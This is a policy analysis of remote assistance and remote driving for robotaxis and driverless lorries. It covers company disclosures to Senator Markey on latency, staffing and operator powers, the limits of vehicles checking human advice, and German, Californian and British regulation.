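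According to Motorhead, none of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. This is expected, because these companies' remote staff give advice and do not drive. The absence of such reports does not show how often bad advice contributed to a crash, since the automated system would still have been driving during the crash.

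Many wrong answers never lead to a crash. Austin, where the mistake came to light, has school buses with cameras that record passing vehicles. Koopman points out that most of the reports come from Austin because of those cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to notice. If the same agent had misread a temporary road sign on an empty street, probably nobody outside Waymo would have known. Waymo can find some errors by monitoring its fleet, which is how it identified the earliest case behind its recall, before any citation.

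The companies also write the crash reports themselves, and the details can be unreliable. Electrek found that in a report on another Austin crash, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" but listed its movement before the crash as "Backing". Accounts from regulators can also change. In its first summary of the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA wrote that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from a school camera and the car, places her between two vehicles waiting in line.

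To explain an operator's mistake, an investigator would need a recording of the operator's screen, including any delay or loss of quality, because the operator may have seen something different from what video of the street shows. The investigator would also need to know when the operator connected, switched cameras and sent a command. For the Austin case, those records could show whether the stop arms ever appeared on the agent's screen. If they did, investigators could examine the agent's attention, the wording of the question and the influence of the other cars. More training in recognising school buses would not have helped if the stop arms never appeared.

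## What companies disclose and what rules require

Companies already keep some of the records an investigator would need. May Mobility, an American automated-vehicle company, records its remote operators' screens throughout their shifts. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, starts recording when an operator opens the remote-assistance software.

Both companies disclosed this in reply to Senator Markey, who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and the other six companies had replied by 26 March. The companies chose what to include in their letters and withheld much of what the senator had asked for.

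### Reported delays and powers

The table combines the letters with figures that the companies later gave the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Delays are one-way.

| Company | Reported delay | What a remote operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None given | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Suggest driving choices, or approve the vehicle's own proposals |
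| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | None given | Give advice, change the car's path, or drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Answer questions and suggest paths |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Assess the scene and suggest a path |

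Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff remotely drive vehicles in service. Its operators may take control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Both of Tesla's known Austin crashes under remote control happened at 10 mph or less.

The delays that companies reported are hard to compare. Markey had asked how long after a vehicle's request a person begins to deal with it, and how long after the person's command the vehicle carries it out. Most of the companies that gave figures reported only how long data take to travel. It is also unclear whether all of them included the delay from the camera and the screen. On the Kia tested in Luxembourg, the camera added far more delay than the network did.

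For remote assistance, the operator's response time matters much more than these delays. Waymo says in its letter that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including latency and the operator's review.

Markey's office objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines have two-thirds more latency than those in the United States. The difference is 100 milliseconds, in which a pedestrian walks about 14 centimetres. The office also cites the claim that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

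### How often operators help

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. May Mobility argued that companies count interventions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the number immaterial because its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests for help before an agent answers. Both companies also treat the figures as commercial secrets.

Waymo's objection is partly valid, because a car that requests help early, in case it needs it, would send many requests without depending much on people. But Waymo could address this by counting only the requests that an agent answered and the car then acted on, and publishing that number. Those are probably the harder requests, since the car has had time to resolve the easy ones itself.

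Waymo's staffing limits how much help humans can give. About 70 agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, for more than 400,000 trips. That is at most about 106 seconds per trip, or 11 seconds per mile, including the time agents spend waiting, checking whether cars are clean and dealing with collisions. This is too little time for continuous supervision, but enough for several short answers on every trip.

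The frequency matters because even a low error rate can produce many errors. If operators answer N requests, get a share e of them wrong, and the vehicle rejects a share c of the wrong answers, the number of wrong answers it acts on is

N × e × (1 − c)

If operators answered 10,000 requests and got 1 per cent wrong, they would give 100 wrong answers. The vehicle would act on five of these if it rejected 95, and on 90 if it rejected only ten. These figures are hypothetical because none of the seven letters includes the number of requests (N), the error rate (e) or the share of wrong answers that the vehicle rejects (c).

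### Shifts, training and targets

Operators' working conditions vary more between companies than the delays do. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and its operators spend just under seven hours a day on active duty. Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours at their desks. Research on vigilance supports frequent breaks, but the simulator studies of remote operation were too short to show how much a long shift impairs an operator.

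Waymo's agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they answer it live, and they recertify every six months. Part of the training uses playback of real events. Applicants also take colour vision and spatial recognition tests, which are among the few selection criteria in the letters that directly concern perception. Zoox's operators receive audio as well as video from the car, so they may notice a siren they would miss with video alone.

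Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. It checks a sample of their answers for quality and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed makes sense when a car is blocking a lane, but it could discourage an agent from checking one more camera, particularly if the company notices every slow answer but only some of the wrong ones.

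Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one site and confirmed that the company follows AVSC's voluntary guidance. The audit is evidence about Waymo's procedures and training, but Waymo's letter includes no figure for how often agents miss a hazard.

### The argument that the vehicle can refuse

The companies' main argument is that an operator's late or partial view matters little under remote assistance, because the automated system never stops driving. It keeps monitoring the road while a request is pending and brakes for pedestrians without human input. When advice arrives, the system compares it with what its sensors detect at that moment and can reject it. If no answer comes or the connection fails, the vehicle can stop somewhere safe. Zoox states in its letter that even if an operator's video or audio is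 out of date, the car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality".

This argument is a good one for avoiding collisions. No remote assistant could react to a child running into the road as quickly as the car can, and the companies don't ask them to. How well the rest of the argument holds depends on the request the vehicle has sent.

When a remote assistant proposes a path around an obstacle, the vehicle can check it well because its sensors can measure most of what would make the path dangerous. Waymo links to a video in which a car waits to follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The assistant may not have seen the cyclist, or the cyclist may have appeared after the assistant replied, but neither matters if the car detects the cyclist before it moves.

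The check protects less well when a path is physically clear but wrong for another reason, such as an empty lane that may lead into a fire crew's working area. May Mobility's operators can approve proposals that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The vehicle must still validate the manoeuvre, but the operator's approval relaxes one of the limits on what it can do.

Suppose a car stops for an object in its lane and the remote assistant identifies it as an empty bag. The car's sensors still detect an object, so if the car rejected every path with an object on it, the assistant's answer would be useless. The car therefore has to give the assistant's judgement more weight than its default of avoiding objects. It can still reject the answer if the object is too tall to be a bag, but it may have no way to detect a brick inside one.

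A vehicle may detect everything in front of it and still be unable to interpret the scene. In the Austin school-bus case, the car's software could not reliably determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it sent the question to a remote agent and then acted on the agent's wrong answer. Checking again with the same software would probably not have resolved the uncertainty. Independent evidence could help, such as a map of school-bus stops or an answer from a second agent who has not seen the first one's.

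Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurance. The case does weaken that assurance for questions about meaning, but it is little evidence against the check on proposed paths, because answering the car's question did not require that check. The office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether latency had made the picture out of date. The agent worked in Michigan, not the Philippines, and ordinary latency is an unlikely cause.

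**Whether to move after a crash.** In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a San Francisco robotaxi run by Cruise, which has since closed its service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A person with a clear view of the pedestrian could have told the car to stay still, but only if the car had waited for the answer. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an operator has confirmed it.

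The operator's view matters most in remote driving, because the operator chooses the car's movements. Tesla's software checks the connection before it accepts commands, and it limits speed and acceleration. These limits reduce the force of a collision, but they do not correct an operator who has misjudged the distance to a fence.

The mix of these requests may also be changing. Motional's letter reports that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. The letter gives shares rather than counts and does not list what makes up the other 94 per cent. If software learns to drive around obstacles before it learns to interpret unusual scenes, the vehicle will have little means of checking the answers to a growing share of requests.

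Stopping is also an imperfect safeguard. In 2023, San Francisco's transport authority complained that driverless cars had blocked traffic lanes for minutes to hours. In December 2025, a power cut in the city disabled traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. Such an event can produce many requests at once, leaving each operator little time for any of them. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can transfer sessions to another centre or take cars out of service.

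### Germany's limits on remote driving

Germany has detailed rules on what a remote driver must be able to perceive. A binding ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Verkehr (federal transport ministry), *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. It covers remote driving, while separate law covers the supervisors of driverless vehicles.

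The ordinance limits total latency to 0.2 seconds. If latency rises above that, the workstation must alert the driver and display a lower speed, which the driver has to reach safely. At this adjusted speed, the car travels no further during the longer delay than it did during 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 / latency in seconds

A car travelling at 50 km/h when latency rises to 0.25 seconds must therefore slow to 40 km/h. This more than offsets the added delay, because a slower car also brakes in less distance. With the timing model's reaction time and braking, the stopping distance falls from about 43 metres to 32.

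The ordinance defines latency as the time until a command reaches the steering or brakes, excluding the time they take to respond. On the Kia in Luxembourg, total latency was about 500 milliseconds, of which the steering mechanism accounted for roughly 270. Latency under the ordinance would therefore be about 230 milliseconds, which would reduce a permitted speed of 50 km/h to 43 km/h. If the steering mechanism counted, the permitted speed would be 20 km/h. The latency limit does not address slow steering, although the separate safety case that the ordinance requires for the whole system might.

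The experiments support some limit on delay, but not specifically 200 milliseconds. Germany's choice of that figure is cautious, since Jernberg and Andersson judged 289 milliseconds manageable and weaving in Neumeier's experiment increased significantly only at 667 milliseconds.

Drivers must also see the current latency, the car's predicted path and an estimated stopping distance that includes the delay. This addresses a problem found in the delay experiments, where participants often failed to notice latency or blamed it on something else. None of those experiments tested whether such a display improves driving. Street sound must not arrive later than the picture, which should help a driver match a horn to the right car.

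The ordinance requires remote drivers to be at least 21, to have held a licence for three years and to be able to make out the relevant information on the workstation's screen. They may drive only one vehicle at a time. Their training must cover latency and how to compensate for it, workload, situation awareness, and how to take over and hand back control, but the ordinance sets no minimum number of hours or kilometres. Vay's records support the case for training, because its drivers made far fewer errors after a few hundred kilometres.

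The requirements for drivers also set no minimum time for studying a scene before taking control. In the timing model, this study time mattered far more than latency.

### California, Britain and voluntary guidance

On 28 April 2026, California adopted regulations that set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). After complaints from the industry, the Department of Motor Vehicles aligned its definitions of the two roles with SAE's J3016 (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). Under these definitions, a remote worker who declares an object harmless counts as an assistant, even though that answer may determine whether the car hits the object.

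The regulations also require companies to report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a live lane and cannot continue until someone drives it or retrieves it. The reports must include how many minutes the car was stopped and what staff tried first. They could provide useful evidence on slow or failed assistance but will contain little about wrong answers from staff, because a car that follows a wrong answer and drives on, as the Waymo did in Austin, has not been immobilised.

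California requires companies to answer calls from emergency services on a dedicated line within 30 seconds, according to Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*. An operator could meet that deadline before understanding anything about the scene.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government license companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board and leaves much of the detail to later regulations. BSI Flex 1887, the British standards body's guide to human factors in remote operation, is voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes it binding.

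The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill on operators' location, latency and qualifications. In Washington, DC, a revised bill from November, which is not law, would let the city limit operators' hours and the number of vehicles each handles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

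These rules and proposals have quite different degrees of experimental support.

| Requirement | Status | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Total latency of 0.2 s, or a lower speed | Binding in Germany | Good for having a limit, weak for this figure |
| Display of current latency | Binding in Germany | Indirect: people misjudge latency, but the display is untested |
| One vehicle per remote driver | Binding in Germany | Indirect: workload rose when people assisted several cars |
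| Training | Binding in Germany and California | Good for practice in remote driving, little for remote assistance |
| Limit on vehicles per operator | Proposed in Washington, DC | Some, but no study establishes a safe number |
| American driving licence for remote assistants | Policy at most of the seven companies | None that compares people with and without one |

Markey's office considers a US driving licence a basic requirement because remote operators influence how vehicles behave on public roads. It criticises Waymo for accepting a local licence from its agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. Knowing local rules plausibly helps an agent answer a question about a school bus, since countries differ on when drivers must stop for one. But Waymo trains its overseas agents in local road rules, and testing how well overseas and US-based agents answer the same recorded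 requests would be more informative than checking which licence they hold.

As a condition of the permit, Germany requires anyone who runs a remotely driven vehicle under the ordinance to fund or arrange an independent scientific study. The study must examine how the vehicle's operation affects traffic safety and the remote driver, and whether the rules are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, so the first could arrive around December 2028, two years before the ordinance expires.
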